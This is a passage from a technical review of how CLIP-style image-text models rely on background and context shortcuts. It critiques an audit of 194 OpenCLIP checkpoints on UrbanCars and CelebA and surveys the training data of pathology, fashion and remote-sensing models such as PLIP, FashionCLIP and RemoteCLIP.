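- spurious visual correlations.

The first two kinds concern language and support the earlier suspicion that a label like "baby pacifier" can match a picture through only one of its words. Larger models were better at telling true images from misleading ones. More detailed prompts also helped, especially against text in images, but a standard template such as "an image of" helped less with ambiguous words.

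The number 220 came from a search of one ViT-B/16 on a fifth of ImageNet's training images. It depends on the threshold and on what the researchers judged to be a failure, and it is not an error rate. The analysis covers only the final layer, so it cannot show where in the network a wrong association arises. The researchers named the components with another CLIP-style model, which may have its own shortcuts.

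Changing a component, or the feature it responds to, and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than attribution alone. In the same study, researchers tested a linear classifier for melanoma this way, after training it on vectors from a CLIP-style model for skin images. The attributions suggested that a red hue in the background pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma". When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A second classifier, trained on vectors with random variation along the red direction, lost only about 5 points of accuracy on melanomas under the same change. For general images, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, 2026) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's vectors raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a widely used test of spurious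 correlations.

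## Comparisons across released general-purpose models

The tests on photographs and edited images covered at most 28 CLIP checkpoints each. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published an audit of 194 checkpoints from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-style models. The checkpoints have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (learned weights), and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at resisting several misleading cues at once and that training data matters more, but their tables support a weaker version of both claims.

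### CelebA and UrbanCars

On CelebA, the model classifies celebrities as blonde or not. Four prompts describe blonde hair, such as "a photo of a person with platinum blonde hair", and eight describe other hair or none. The four groups combine hair colour with gender, and accuracy is usually lowest on blond men. The shortcut tested is gender, rather than background as in the animal photographs.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of cars cut out of photographs and pasted into the centre of new scenes, each with a smaller object to the car's right. The car, scene and object can each be urban or country, which gives eight groups. Urban scenes include alleys and petrol stations, and country scenes are forest, field and desert roads. Urban objects are street furniture, such as fire hydrants and parking meters, and country objects are cows,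 horses and sheep. In the two hardest groups, the scene and object both contradict the car, as when a pickup, a country car, stands in an alley beside a traffic light.

To keep the scenery out of the prompts, Sarridis and colleagues named types of car: compact, sports and sedan for urban, and truck, jeep and pickup for country. This creates a problem of its own. Of the 68 car models that Li and colleagues labelled as country, only 23 are pickups or Jeeps. Nearly all the others are SUVs, vans and minivans, which no prompt names, so a model that sees a minivan perfectly well must still choose between "truck" and "compact". (One of the 68 is an Aston Martin convertible, whose coupé version counts as urban.)

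### Correlations with size and data

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. The value is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Property of the checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
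| image size | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Only the 0.05 correlation between parameters and UrbanCars accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it depends on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with the 80 templates normally used for ImageNet, it rose to 0.19, a value they mark as significant when it is the correlation with image size. The correlation with data size rose to 0.49. Larger models may therefore have an advantage on UrbanCars, but it is small at most and far smaller than on ImageNet.

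The result looks less surprising when broken down by group. Parameter count correlates with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and the accompanying object (such as a cow or a parking meter) both agree with the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicts, 0.25 when only the object conflicts and 0.16 when both do. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context. If they exploited backgrounds better, the correlation should weaken when the background conflicts, but it barely does. Most of the weakening occurs when the object conflicts. Larger models may be better at recognising small objects and so be more easily misled by them, though the audit did not test this.

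### What a score of 31% means on a two-way choice

A model that could not tell the car types apart and ignored everything else in the image would score about 50% in every group. The largest MetaCLIP 2 model in the audit, a ViT-bigG/14 with 378-pixel images, scored 31.2% in its worst group, so it was wrong more than twice as often as it was right. With a score this far below 50%, something in the images must be biasing the model towards the wrong class. On UrbanCars, that is probably the context.

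This weakness is not apparent from the model's general ability, as it scored 83.0% on ImageNet. A SigLIP model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.1%) scored 86.4% in its worst group on UrbanCars, and even a smaller MetaCLIP 2 model, a ViT-H/14 with the same training data and image size as the first model, scored 76.8%.

Sampling error is too small to explain gaps of this size. Li and colleagues report 500 test images in their appendix, while *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports 1,000. The two figures agree if the 500 is per car type. A total of 1,000 means 125 images per group. This also fits the audit, where scores for single checkpoints rise in steps of 0.8 points, or one image in 125. A score of 31.2% is then 39 correct answers, with a margin of error of 8 points either way.

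Smaller differences call for more caution. For two models that score around 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and less if they fail on the same pictures. Taking the minimum over eight groups also lowers the score. A model with a true accuracy of 60% in every group would get a worst-group score of about 54% on average.

A preference for one label can also cause a low score. The two models in the next table are invented. To keep the table short, I include only the four groups in which the background and object agree.

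| Group | Model misled by context | Model that favours "urban" |
|---|---|---|
| country car, country surroundings | 95% | 38% |
| country car, urban surroundings | 31% | 31% |
| urban car, urban surroundings | 96% | 97% |
| urban car, country surroundings | 42% | 95% |

Both models have a worst-group accuracy of 31%, but the one in the right-hand column hardly reacts to the surroundings. The difference shows in the average accuracy over the two groups in which the surroundings conflict with the car, which is 63% for that model and 36.5% for the other. A preference for answering "urban" lowers accuracy on one car type and raises it on the other, so it cannot bring this average below 50% on its own.

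Sarridis and colleagues report only the lowest group accuracy for each checkpoint, so readers cannot run this check on the ViT-bigG. The prompts make a preference for "urban" quite plausible, since a minivan may resemble a compact car more than a truck. The weakest models in the audit also score far below 50%. Those trained on 13 million pairs average 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars, and models that recognise so little probably default to one answer. Context is still the likelier explanation for the ViT-bigG, because the earlier UrbanCars test found accuracies of only 33–36% when the background alone conflicted, although that test's class names may have matched the scenery.

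Li and colleagues advised against relying on worst-group accuracy, because it mostly reflects the groups in which both cues conflict with the class. They proposed measuring how much accuracy drops when the background conflicts, when the object conflicts, and when both do. Reporting all three drops for each checkpoint would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Model size with other things equal

Larger models often also have newer training data and smaller patches. To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of checkpoints that differ only in encoder size, giving 26 pairs. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, and the average gain over all 26 was 2.6 points. On average, the larger model was 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars pairs split almost evenly, with 12 gains, 13 losses and one tie.

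The table shows six of the 11 sets. CLIPA is a variant of CLIP that takes less compute to train. The "g" and "gopt" encoders are between H and bigG in size.

| Family and training data | Image size | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy, from smaller to larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L 72.8%, H 48.8%, g 70.0%, bigG 78.4% |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L 48.0%, H 26.8%, bigG 55.6% |
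| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L 52.8%, H 79.2%, bigG 58.4% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | H 76.8%, bigG 31.2% |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | B 61.6%, L 36.8% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B 82.4%, L 34.4%, gopt 50.4% |

These scores vary irregularly with model size. The ViT-H is the worst of the LAION-2B models and the best of the CLIPA models, by margins well beyond sampling error. The differences of 20 or 40 points between neighbouring sizes seem to come from the individual checkpoints, and a preference between "truck" and "sedan" that varies from checkpoint to checkpoint would produce this pattern.

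The average loss of 4.2 points comes from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which share a training dataset. In all five sets with both a ViT-B and a ViT-L from these families, the ViT-L scored 10 to 48 points lower. Without the nine SigLIP pairs, the other 17 show an average gain of 1.5 points. The matched comparisons are therefore good evidence that a larger encoder does not reliably help on UrbanCars, but not that it hurts.

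### Patch size and image size

Seven pairs of ViT-B models differ in patch size. The table gives their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

| Training data | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |
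| WebLI-10B (SigLIP 2) | 80.4% | 79.2% |

Models with larger patches scored 6.8 points lower on average. All three losses of more than 2 points are in models trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so more training data may make up for larger patches. In the DataComp pair, the model with 32-pixel patches scored higher, but it is also 4.5 points better on ImageNet, where every other pair loses accuracy with larger patches, so the two models probably differ in more than patch size. On CelebA, models with larger patches scored 1.6 points higher on average, perhaps because a face fills the picture and recognising hair colour requires little detail.

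Some models rank differently on COVAR, the set of edited pictures with new backgrounds, than on UrbanCars. OpenAI's two ViT-B encoders scored about the same on COVAR for objects of normal size, but differed by 21.6 points on UrbanCars. Of the DataComp models, the one with 16-pixel patches did better on COVAR, while the one with 32-pixel patches did better on UrbanCars. The choice of test can therefore change which checkpoint appears better.

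Image resolution matters less. In 25 matched comparisons, higher resolution added 3.4 points on UrbanCars and made almost no difference on CelebA. On COVAR, *Concept Regions Matter* found that a SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 was more accurate with 512-pixel images than with 384-pixel images, but it made background-driven errors on about 7.1% of images at both resolutions.

### The 25-point claim about curation

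Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, average 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered, average 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone, but the comparison cannot support that conclusion.

The two averages come from different kinds of model. On all three tests, DFNDR-2B's average is within 1.5 points of that of MobileCLIP2, a family of small, efficient models, so the two groups probably consist largely of the same checkpoints. Any advantage of the MobileCLIP2 design would therefore be mistaken for an advantage of the data. DFNDR-2B's developers also added training signals produced by other models to the filtered data. DFN-2B was built with the same filtering approach but without those signals, and its models average 62.8%, only 9 points above CommonCrawl-2.5B.

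CommonCrawl-2.5B may itself have been filtered. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) trained the same ViT-L/14 on raw and filtered versions of a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, using the same code and amount of compute. The model reached 72.3% on ImageNet with the raw pool and 79.2% with the best filtered subset, DataComp-1B. In the audit, the ViT-L/14 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scored 77.9%, which is high for raw web data.

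One counterexample in the audit's table is that models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on CommonPool-1B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, both average 62.0% on UrbanCars. This doesn't prove that filtering is useless, because the models' training differed greatly despite the datasets' similar names. Gadre and colleagues selected DataComp-1B from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and the model they trained on it was larger and processed ten times as many examples as the ViT-B/16 they trained at the one-billion scale. The DataComp-1B models in the audit did no better on UrbanCars even though they average 77.3% on ImageNet, compared with 54.0% for the CommonPool-1B models.

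The patch-size table allows a fairer comparison of the same encoder trained on different datasets. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scores 9.6 points higher than one trained on DataComp-1B. But a ViT-L/14 or ViT-H/14 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scores more than 20 points lower than the same encoder trained on LAION-2B, which is only loosely filtered. A ViT-B/16 trained on MetaCLIP-400M scores 20 points higher than one trained on OpenAI's dataset, although MetaCLIP-400M was designed to imitate that dataset. Scores clearly differ widely between datasets, but the differences don't match how strictly the data was filtered. Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven groups matched by family, patch size and image size, and found that larger and curated datasets tended to do better. They do not mention matching the length of training.

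DFN-5B has the most consistent record of any curated dataset. Its models average 77.0% on UrbanCars, have the highest averages on ImageNet and CelebA, and also did well on CounterAnimal and COVAR. But the DFN-5B models among the audit's best performers all use ViT-H encoders, so this record reflects the combination of the dataset and a large encoder.

### More data from the same source

The correlation of 0.41 between data size and UrbanCars accuracy is partly due to the weakest models. Average accuracy is 21.2% with 13 million CommonPool pairs and 40.7% with 128 million. Above a few hundred million pairs, extra data from the same source adds much less. Average accuracy is 60.3% with LAION-400M and 62.2% with LAION-2B, which is five times as large. Results on CounterAnimal similarly show no reliable gain from more data alone.

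Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, reached a compatible conclusion after testing 84 zero-shot CLIP models. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs for factors such as an unusual background or pose, and compared each model's accuracy on those photographs with its overall accuracy. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend between the two accuracies, so more data improved accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds only as far as it improved accuracy in general.

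The source of the training data also affects how well models handle backgrounds, but which source is better depends on the benchmark. Tu and colleagues found that, after accounting for overall accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data handled backgrounds better than those trained on LAION. OpenAI's data also has a slight advantage over LAION-2B on CounterAnimal. On UrbanCars, however, OpenAI's models average 48.7%, nearly 12 points below those trained on LAION-400M. Tests with real photographs and tests with pasted cars evidently measure different weaknesses. *Data Matters Most* (2025) identifies the data source as the main influence on social bias, and reports that larger models and datasets are not automatically fairer.

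More data also cannot remove a link that the data itself contains. Li and colleagues found that many web pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that LAION contains such pictures. When they added a similar watermark to ImageNet's test photographs, accuracy on cartons rose by 12 percentage points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and by 16 for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B. The class has only 50 pictures, so the difference between the two gains is just two pictures, but the larger model, trained on more data, was no less susceptible.

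### Why the tests disagree about model size

On CounterAnimal, larger models lose fewer points on the hard backgrounds. On UrbanCars, size has almost no relation to worst-group accuracy. On COVAR, whether the larger model does better depends on how background-driven errors are counted. From DataComp's ViT-B/16 to its ViT-L/14, these errors rise from 14.2% to 15.7% of all errors but fall from 6.3% to 5.9% of all pictures, because the larger model makes fewer errors of every kind.

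Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how much fine-grained recognition each test requires. In CounterAnimal and COVAR, a model must choose one name out of 1,000, so a model that is better at telling similar species apart gains accuracy on every background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* supports this reading, since two strong models kept nearly the same gap after the background was removed. UrbanCars has only two broad classes, so skill at fine distinctions matters less and the score depends more on which answer the surroundings favour.

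The misleading cues also differ in strength. Grass behind a polar bear is unusual but does not suggest one particular wrong answer among 1,000, whereas on UrbanCars a forest road and a cow both suggest the only other answer. When the background was the conflicting cue, larger models did better (the correlation of 0.49), which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that size helps with unusual backgrounds. The results of the two tests differ mainly because of the second cue, such as the cow.

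The comparison also depends on how results are scored. Wang and colleagues averaged over 45 animal classes, so a checkpoint's quirks on individual classes tend to cancel out. With a minimum over eight groups, a quirk in one group can determine the whole score. A fair test of model size would use the same pictures for both measures and report every group, but none of these studies does that.

### How much 194 checkpoints can establish

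Of the 194 checkpoints, 85 are standard CLIP Vision Transformers. The full set covers just 16 families, and many checkpoints share a dataset or a training recipe, so they are not independent observations. Even different kinds of models tend to have the same weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured, for each class, how much accuracy 89 image models lost on pictures without the usual spurious cues. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

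The usual significance tests do not account for this overlap. If the checkpoints carried only as much information as 50 unrelated ones, the correlation of 0.27 between ImageNet and UrbanCars accuracy would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level, but the correlation of 0.41 for data size still would be. Fifty is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right number.

The audit also covers no specialised domain. Its datasets are general collections of web images, and its two shortcut tests involve celebrities' hair and composite pictures of cars. It therefore provides no direct evidence on whether smaller patches help with pathology slides, or whether training on filtered satellite images produces a more robust model than training on unfiltered ones. Sarridis and colleagues name medical imaging as an area for future work.

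## What pathology, fashion and remote-sensing models are trained on

A contrastive loss can reward a background cue only if the background varies between pictures and the captions vary with it. Snow can become a cue for polar bears because most web pictures contain no snow. If every picture has the same white backdrop, the backdrop cannot help match an image to its caption, so the loss does not reward using it. But training on such pictures also doesn't teach the model to ignore grass, sky or furniture.

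PLIP (pathology), FashionCLIP (clothing and accessories) and RemoteCLIP (aerial and satellite images) are versions of OpenAI's CLIP trained further with a contrastive loss. Their developers report that each model outperforms CLIP in its domain.

### PLIP and pathology on Twitter

PLIP (Pathology Language-Image Pre-training) came out of Stanford University in 2023. The project's description, as reproduced in the software directory Project Awesome, calls it a fine-tuned version of the original CLIP. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a 2026 review, lists its image encoder as a ViT-B/32 that works on small areas of a slide.

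The training set, OpenPath, has 208,414 image-text pairs. According to Dark Daily, a trade publication for clinical laboratories, 116,504 of them came from tweets, 59,869 from replies to tweets, and 32,041 from elsewhere on the web, including LAION. Stanford Medicine reports that the researchers searched English-language tweets from 2006 to 2022 for 32 hashtags that pathologists use for their subspecialties, then removed retweets, sensitive posts and images that did not show pathology. They included the replies with the most likes but left out those with question marks, which suggest doubt.

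Pathologists wrote these texts to discuss cases with colleagues, not to train a model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Researchers Tap into Medical Twitter To Create Powerful New Analysis Tool* (2023), a pathologist might post a puzzling image and ask what it shows, and colleagues would answer. A text about one patient's unusual case is more likely than a standard phrase to describe what distinguishes the image. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, such detail makes a contrastive model more robust.

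Pathology images mostly show stained tissue, so their context includes the stain, the magnification, the neighbouring tissue, and the microscope or camera, rather than landscape or furniture. Some of this context is informative. Pathologists use the stain Congo red to look for amyloid, a protein deposit, so an image with that stain is more likely than most to have a caption about amyloid. A model could learn to link the word "amyloid" to the stain's colour and then make mistakes on samples that test negative.

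Models can detect such cues. *Interpretable multimodal deep learning for real-time pan-tissue pan-disease pathology search* (2020) trained classifiers on 13,626 images from 25 pathologists on Twitter, along with images from medical articles, to recognise the stain, the tissue and the type of disease. The classifiers scored between 0.805 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also varied with magnification when *Multi Resolution Pathology Language Pre training* (2025) trained PLIP and three similar models further at a single magnification between 5× and 40×.

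PLIP achieved F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on new datasets, according to Stanford Medicine. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. But a comparison with PLIP's best-known successor shows that its performance depends strongly on the task.

### CONCH and larger pathology collections

*A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CONCH, which was trained on 1.17 million image-caption pairs, more than five times as many as PLIP. The pairs came from educational material and from articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of medical research. Figures in these sources often contain several pictures with one shared caption, so Lu and colleagues trained one model to find the pathology images, another to split the captions, and a third to match each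 image to its part of the caption. This produced 1.79 million pairs, and they removed about a third because the tissue was not human.

CONCH's developers first trained its image and text encoders separately and then trained them together, according to a copy of the model card hosted by AlphaNeural. The second stage combined the contrastive loss with a captioning loss, which trains the model to predict the words of the caption. Unlike PLIP, CONCH did not start from a CLIP checkpoint, so it could not have inherited links between objects and backgrounds from one.

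The table gives zero-shot accuracy, with each class weighted equally. For the first three tasks, the models scored small areas of a slide and combined the highest scores into one answer.

| Task | PLIP | CONCH |
|---|---|---|
| lung cancer subtypes | 78.7% | 90.7% |
| kidney cancer subtypes | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| breast cancer subtypes | 50.7% | 91.3% |
| colorectal tissue types | 67.4% | 79.1% |
| lung tissue types | 62.4% | 71.9% |

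PLIP's zero-shot classification of breast cancer was close to guessing. When Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled slides for each of the three cancer tasks, PLIP's image encoder reached an average of 87.3%, compared with 91.4% for CONCH's. PLIP's image vectors therefore contained much of the necessary information, and a large part of CONCH's zero-shot lead seems to come from matching images to medical terms better. Lu and colleagues do not expect zero-shot classification to be accurate enough yet for most clinical uses.

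Later collections are larger, but they can be less varied than their image counts suggest. *A vision-language foundation model for precision oncology* (2025) describes MUSK, which was first trained on 50 million images from 11,577 patients, about 4,300 per patient, and then on one million image-text pairs. *Multi Resolution Pathology Language Pre training* describes MR-PLIP, which uses machine-written captions at several magnifications. Its model card, Hugging Face's *MR-PLIP*, lists 34 million images. They come from about 20,000 slides, so roughly 1,700 images from each slide share a stain and a laboratory.

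In *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*, Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) trained PRISM2, the newest of these models, on 2.3 million whole slides, more than 100 times as many as MR-PLIP. PRISM2 represents whole slides instead of small areas.

### FashionCLIP and the white background

Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive language and vision learning of general fashion concepts*, trained FashionCLIP on about 700,000 products from the catalogue of Farfetch, an online luxury retailer. The full catalogue has over 800,000 products from more than 3,000 brands. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Fashion CLIP* (2023), each image is the standard product picture, with the item on a white background and no people. The caption joins short highlights, such as "long sleeves" or "Armani", to a brief description, such as "80s styled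 t-shirt".

Farfetch also has rules for item placement and lighting. This uniformity rules out the simplest version of the shortcut suggested earlier for clothing catalogues, in which each brand has its own backdrop. Placement could still become a cue if, for example, photographers always showed boots from the side and sandals from above.

The captions can also link a product to something outside the picture, as in the model card's example, "blue shoes for a woman". No woman is in the picture, so the model can match the word "woman" only through the style of the shoes. The card warns that the data associates aspects of clothing with specific people, and that the model favours centred products on a white background.

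Chia and colleagues started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and trained it for about ten hours on a rented machine, which cost $31. They then gave the model captions from the catalogue and checked how often the right product was among its top five results.

| Products searched | CLIP | FashionCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from the ordinary test set | 22% | 61% |
| 1,500 from a category left out of training | 28% | 57% |
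| 1,700 from two brands left out of training | 27% | 55% |

FashionCLIP's lead shrank from 39 points to about 29 on the unfamiliar category and brands, so part of its advantage probably depends on familiarity with the catalogue. The test sets differ in size and in how similar their products are, so the exact loss is hard to judge.

The gains were much smaller in zero-shot classification. F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.39 on Farfetch's own test set, from 0.63 to 0.67 on KAGL, another set of products on white backgrounds, and from 0.45 to 0.47 on DEEP, whose pictures include people. The next version's results are evidence against attributing the small gain on DEEP to the people in its pictures.

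In March 2023 the developers released FashionCLIP 2.0, which started from a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The model card compares both versions of FashionCLIP with the original models they were built on, using KAGL, DEEP and FMNIST, a set of tiny greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Test set | OpenAI parent | First FashionCLIP | LAION parent | FashionCLIP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAGL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
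| DEEP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FMNIST | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The paper gives slightly lower scores for the first FashionCLIP, 0.71 on FMNIST and 0.47 on DEEP. This time the gain from fashion training was larger on DEEP than on KAGL. The choice of parent model mattered more than the fashion training. The LAION model, without further training on Farfetch, beat the first FashionCLIP on all three tests.

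Chia and colleagues also looked for signs that a supervised classifier would rely on spurious features of one dataset. They froze FashionCLIP's image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its vectors with Farfetch's category labels. The classifier's F1 was higher than that of zero-shot classification on Farfetch pictures (0.90 against 0.75) and on KAGL (0.88 against 0.76), but lower on FMNIST (0.60 against 0.78). They consider the lower FMNIST score a possible sign of such reliance. The lack of colour and detail in FMNIST pictures may explain part of it, though zero-shot classification scored much higher on the same pictures.

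The developers also had trouble deciding when to stop training because, according to the model card, the loss on held-out Farfetch products was a poor guide to performance on other datasets. Those products have the same white background and caption style as the training set, so the loss on them cannot show whether the model relies on either.

### Newer fashion models

Marqo, a search company, released Marqo-FashionCLIP, which started from a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. Marqo broadened the training text to include categories, styles, colours, materials, keywords and fine details. The model card does not give the number of products in the training set or describe the image backgrounds.

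In Marqo's own tests on six fashion datasets, its fashion model placed the right product in the top ten results 29.0% of the time, compared with 24.9% for FashionCLIP 2.0. The general-purpose model it was built on had no fashion training but scored 26.1%, also beating FashionCLIP 2.0, perhaps because it uses smaller image patches. FashionCLIP 2.0 was better than that general-purpose model at finding products by category.

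A second model, Marqo-FashionSigLIP, was trained with the same method, starting from a SigLIP model. Marqo claims an improvement of up to 57% over FashionCLIP on its search measures.

### RemoteCLIP and captions made from boxes

For *RemoteCLIP*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had only about 13,700 aerial and satellite images with human-written captions. A ViT-L/14 trained on these alone overfitted severely, so they converted the labels of 14 other datasets into captions. The combined training set has 165,745 images with five captions each, or 828,725 pairs. About 92% of the images have captions generated from labels.

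Ten of the 14 datasets mark each object with a rectangular box and a class name. The other four label every pixel, so Liu and colleagues first traced the outline of each connected region and drew the smallest box around it. Fixed rules then produced five captions per image:

1. One caption names the objects in the centre.
2. One names the objects elsewhere.
3. Three give the numbers of randomly chosen objects, with "many" or "a lot of" for more than ten.

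These captions can mention only what the original dataset labelled. One source, HRSC, has 1,055 satellite images and labels only ships, so the captions generated from it never mention the surrounding water. Water can still help the model match such an image to a caption about ships, as snow can with polar bears. Pictures of ships in dry dock could help show whether RemoteCLIP relies on the water.

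The captions are also repetitive. AU-AIR, a drone dataset with eight object classes, supplies about a fifth of the images, so a random batch of 256 contains about 51 AU-AIR images, and several of their captions probably fit the same picture. Gao and colleagues analysed this problem in chest X-rays, where it rewarded the model for matching incidental details. RemoteCLIP might similarly match the look of a source dataset's images to the typical vocabulary of its captions.

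Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of caption contributed. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50, with average recall on three retrieval tests and average zero-shot accuracy on 12 classification datasets.

| Further training | Retrieval | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (OpenAI's CLIP) | – | 50.6% |
| captions from boxes | 9.8% | 21.4% |
| captions from pixel labels | 7.2% | 14.6% |
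| both kinds of generated caption | 10.2% | 24.1% |
| captions by people | 36.3% | 48.8% |
| all captions | 42.0% | 53.5% |

When trained on generated captions alone, the model lost more than half its zero-shot accuracy on aerial and satellite images, the domain it was being trained on. The retrieval tests favour the human-written captions because both come from the same three datasets, but the classification tests mostly use other datasets. The generated captions helped only when combined with the small human-captioned set, raising accuracy by about 5 points over that set alone.

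### What the images from above have in common

All the pictures show the ground from above in ordinary colour. They rarely show sky and never show interiors, and little blocks the view of objects. About 35% come from drones, which fly lower than satellites and can film at an angle. Some sources cover few places. CARPK, for example, has 1,568 pictures of four car parks.

An overhead picture has no natural top or bottom, so Liu and colleagues randomly rotated the training images by quarter turns. This prevents the model from using orientation as a cue. In a separate test, the rotation raised retrieval scores by about a point and left zero-shot accuracy unchanged.

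Many of the classification tests use place labels, such as "harbour" or "forest". The setting is part of what these labels mean, so using it is not a shortcut. Water, for example, is valid evidence for the label "harbour" but only scene context for the label "ship".

RemoteCLIP comes in three sizes, and training the largest took 233 hours on four graphics cards. Average zero-shot accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the ResNet-50, 6.4 for the ViT-B/32 and 5.6 for the ViT-L/14. The largest model beat the previous best method by about 9 points on the retrieval datasets RSITMD and RSICD.

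The averages hide some large drops. The ViT-B/32 rose from 65.7% to 91.3% on AID, a set of aerial scenes, but fell from 47.1% to 36.0% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land cover. Liu and colleagues suspect that the EuroSAT score fell because its images are only 64 pixels wide, while most of the training images have a much higher resolution. They also note that land cover differs from the object-rich scenes in the training data.

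OpenAI's largest CLIP model scored 59.6% zero-shot on EuroSAT, but 98.1% with a linear classifier trained on its image vectors. As with PLIP and breast cancer, the vectors already contained the information needed to classify the images, but the text prompts failed to extract it.

### GeoRSCLIP and broader sources

GeoRSCLIP, a later remote-sensing model, draws on a much wider range of text than RemoteCLIP. *A Survey on Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) lists 11 general image-text collections among GeoRSCLIP's sources, including LAION-2B, and three collections of labelled satellite images (BigEarthNet, fMoW and MillionAID). RemoteCLIP's generated captions come from the labels in 14 datasets built for detecting or outlining objects. Web captions can mention places, events and surroundings that those labels leave out, but they can also introduce new accidental links, such as between a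 region's name and its typical landscape.

The table compares the main models and their successors. A dash marks details missing from the model card or survey. The last column lists cues from ordinary photographs that are rare or absent in the training data, although a model built from a general-purpose one may still respond to them.

| Model | Parent | Data size | Typical background | Caption source | General-image cues left out |
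|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 208,414 pairs | stained tissue | tweets, replies, web text | landscapes, sky, rooms |
| CONCH | no CLIP parent | 1.17 million pairs | stained human tissue | educational material, medical articles | landscapes, sky, rooms |
| FashionCLIP | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32; LAION-2B for version 2.0 | about 700,000 products | plain white | catalogue highlights and descriptions | people, streets, rooms, landscapes |
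| Marqo-FashionCLIP | LAION-2B ViT-B/16 | – | – | descriptions, categories, styles, colours, materials | – |
| RemoteCLIP | OpenAI CLIP, three sizes | 165,745 images, 828,725 pairs | land or water from above | 8% of images by people, 92% from boxes or pixel labels | eye-level views, rooms, most sky |
| GeoRSCLIP | – | – (14 source collections) | land or water from above | web captions, text for labelled images | eye-level views, rooms, most sky |

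## How specialised models behave on general images

Nobody appears to have published a test of PLIP, FashionCLIP, RemoteCLIP or GeoRSCLIP on ordinary photographs with varied backgrounds. The comparisons on CounterAnimal, COVAR and UrbanCars cover only general-purpose models, and tests of specialised models mostly stay inside their domains. *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (2024) changed the brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour of images and found that several of these changes strongly affected PLIP, but it used only pathology images. *S-CLIP* (2023) compared a CLIP ViT-B/32 before and after further training on remote-sensing captions. Average zero-shot accuracy on five sets of aerial images rose from 61.7% to 77.5%. This is the right kind of comparison, because both models have the same encoder, but it did not include general images.

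The evidence on how specialised models use everyday backgrounds is therefore indirect. It comes partly from measurements of forgetting and partly from experiments in which researchers restricted the training data.

### Forgetting in wildlife models

The clearest measurements of forgetting come from models for plants and animals. *BioCLIP* (2023) describes a model for recognising species, trained on about 10 million images of living things. In *DALIP* (2025), Wu, Xie and colleagues tested this model and ArborCLIP, a similar model trained on 40 million images, on five general datasets. The table compares them with two general-purpose models that have the same ViT-B/16 encoder. The row for random guessing follows from the number of classes in each dataset.

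| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | Car models | Pet breeds | Scenes | Plants and fungi (five sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
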